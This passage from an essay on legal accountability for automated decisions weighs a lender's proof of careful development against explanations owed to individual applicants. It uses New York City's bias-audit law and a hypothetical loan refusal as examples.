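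One possible standard for careful development is what most of the industry does. Bryson and Theodorou (2019) argue in *How Society Can Maintain Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* that courts and governments can hold organisations to demonstrated community standards of good practice. If most companies refuse on ethical grounds to sell their users' data, a company that sells it cannot easily claim to have behaved properly. This standard works less well when the whole industry is lax. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 American case, a court held a tugboat company liable for lacking working radios even though most tugs had none, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

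Kroll proposes a theory of software malpractice, like that in medicine, under which a mistake would create liability only if more responsible behaviour could have avoided it. But he acknowledged in 2018 that what counts as sufficiently responsible behaviour was "almost entirely unexplored", and NIST's draft framework still leaves each organisation to choose its own tests.

### New York City's hiring law

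Even a clear duty to produce records does not ensure that anyone produces or checks them. Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers may use certain automated tools for hiring and promotion only if they have had a bias audit done and give the required notices. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, according to its *AEDT FAQ*.

The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and racial groups. Its main figure is the impact ratio:

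impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law requires employers to publish the ratio, but it doesn't set a minimum. An employer could therefore comply while publishing evidence that its tool disadvantages women.

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. The study checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer without an audit has no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the law, or is ignoring the law.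 Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases, but employers with worse results may have chosen not to publish.

The audits can also vary. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules largely let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers can exclude some historical data if they disclose this. Two honest auditors could therefore reach different results for the same tool.

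In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The auditors found enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the DCWP handled complaints and checked compliance (DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026)). The DCWP had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the auditors found 17 potential cases among the same companies (RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026)).

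The DCWP had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit, according to the comptroller's announcement, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. The department was looking for violations in records that violators had no reason to publish. It promised improvements. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) told companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department, which had more money and staff. This warning was about the department's work in general.

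The New York experience is only indirect evidence about Bryson's proposal, because a bias audit measures a tool's results rather than the care that went into building it. But it does show that requiring records achieves little unless inspectors can find out who must keep them. Kroll anticipated part of this problem when he wrote that systems can stay opaque even when the necessary data exist, because the authorities fail to act on the data. A right to an explanation has a similar weakness, since rejected candidates who do not know that software screened them cannot ask for one.

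### Questioning people and testing models

In another interview, Appian's *AI Expert Joanna Bryson Dishes on Due Diligence*, Bryson illustrates the third premise with a bank that has an accounting problem. The bank checks whether the accounts are right and does not look at the synapses in the accountant's brain. The analogy is good, but it also supports the applicant. A customer who disputes one entry in a bank statement wants that entry checked, and proof that the accountant was well trained and followed every procedure would not settle the dispute.

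An accountant can also answer questions. If a loan officer had refused application 4417, the applicant's lawyer could have questioned the officer under oath about which figures mattered and why a similar applicant got a loan the week before. Bryson acknowledges that automation may leave fewer people who can testify about their recollections and motives. According to DataIQ's *Regulate AI architecture, says professor*, she has said that a court can judge whether a human witness seems to be lying but cannot do this with AI. She argues that code, logs, measurements of reliability and outcomes can provide evidence instead.

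People's accounts of their own reasons are also less reliable than they seem. Doshi-Velez and colleagues cite a 1977 article in which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence that people often do not know what influenced them. In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. A loan officer who disliked an applicant's surname might likewise give income as the reason for a decision, and might sincerely believe it.

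An investigator can rerun the application through an archived model with a different surname, but can't run the same test on the officer, who would remember the case and guess the purpose of the question.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that a company has to plan for explanations when it designs an AI system, by storing the data and defining the relevant factors, whereas a person can usually offer some account afterwards. If a lender didn't foresee questions about age and never recorded applicants' ages, it may be unable to test whether its model used something else as a stand-in for age. When records are missing, courts can sometimes draw an inference against the party that should have kept them.

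Cross-examination is also still useful for decisions people made. A lawyer could ask the head of credit why the lender suspended the employee check, and ask the engineer what anyone could have reviewed in 40 seconds. Their answers could show whether the lender took care, but neither of them decided application 4417.

### What each side gets right

One large advantage of proof of process over individual explanations is that it can protect people who never complain. Most rejected applicants will not ask for reasons, and those who do see only their own case. Doshi-Velez and colleagues accept that some kinds of discrimination show up only in aggregate. A lender might send a thousand applicants reasonable-sounding explanations without revealing that its model treats freelancers badly. A regulator who examines the lender's tests and outcomes might find this pattern and have it corrected for all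 freelancers.

The case for explanations rests on the errors that remain despite careful development. A document reader that passed 3,000 clean tests could still misread almost 200 payslips a year at a large lender. Proof that the tests were excellent would not help those applicants. Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that statistical evidence about a system cannot establish blame or innocence in a particular decision. If the lender could end every dispute by proving due care, better tests would make it harder for these applicants to get their cases corrected.

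A simpler model would reduce the conflict. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, call explanations added to opaque models "fool's gold" for policymakers who want transparency. They prefer models that people can interpret directly, though they admit these may be less accurate. InfoQ reported that Bryson also thinks the law should favour the simplest AI that does the job. If the lender used a points formula, it could document its choices and show the applicant the arithmetic.

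### What proof of process could settle

How much the lender's proof would help depends on what the applicant claims:

| Claim | Main issue | Could proof of careful process settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Whether the lender took reasonable care | Yes, if there is a clear standard and the records describe the system that refused the loan |
| Intentional discrimination | Whether the lender treated the applicant worse because of a protected characteristic | No, but it could be evidence of the lender's intentions |
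| Discriminatory effect | Whether the system disadvantages a group, and whether the lender can justify this | Partly, because it could support the justification |
| Wrong data | Whether the recorded income was correct | No |
| Denial of reasons | Whether the lender gave the explanation that the law requires | No |

Bryson's argument works best for negligence claims, though many legal systems restrict these claims when the losses are purely financial. In application 4417, the argument would probably hurt the lender, because the file shows a known fault and a waiver of the employee check, but no test of the repair.

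If a loan applicant claims sex discrimination, the lender's records might show that it removed sex from the data and tested for bias. But other information in the data could still have served as a proxy for sex. The applicant would want to see the outcomes for men and women, and the result of rerunning the application with the relevant details changed.

Careful development does little to answer a claim that the data was wrong. If the payslip shows 2,510 a month and the log shows 2,150, the lender used the wrong figure, however well it had tested the payslip reader. The lender would have to correct the figure and rerun version 2.3 to find out whether the mistake changed the result.

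A lender can also withhold the required reasons for refusing someone credit, even if its system is flawless. The system's development records would not show the main reasons for that refusal.

The applicant may need those reasons before making any of the other claims. Zerilli notes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that people may need to know how a decision about them was reached to challenge or appeal it. If the lender's letter gave low income as the main reason and included the figure of 2,150, the applicant could compare it with the payslip the same day. A letter that proved only how carefully the lender had tested its software would give the applicant no reason to check the payslip.
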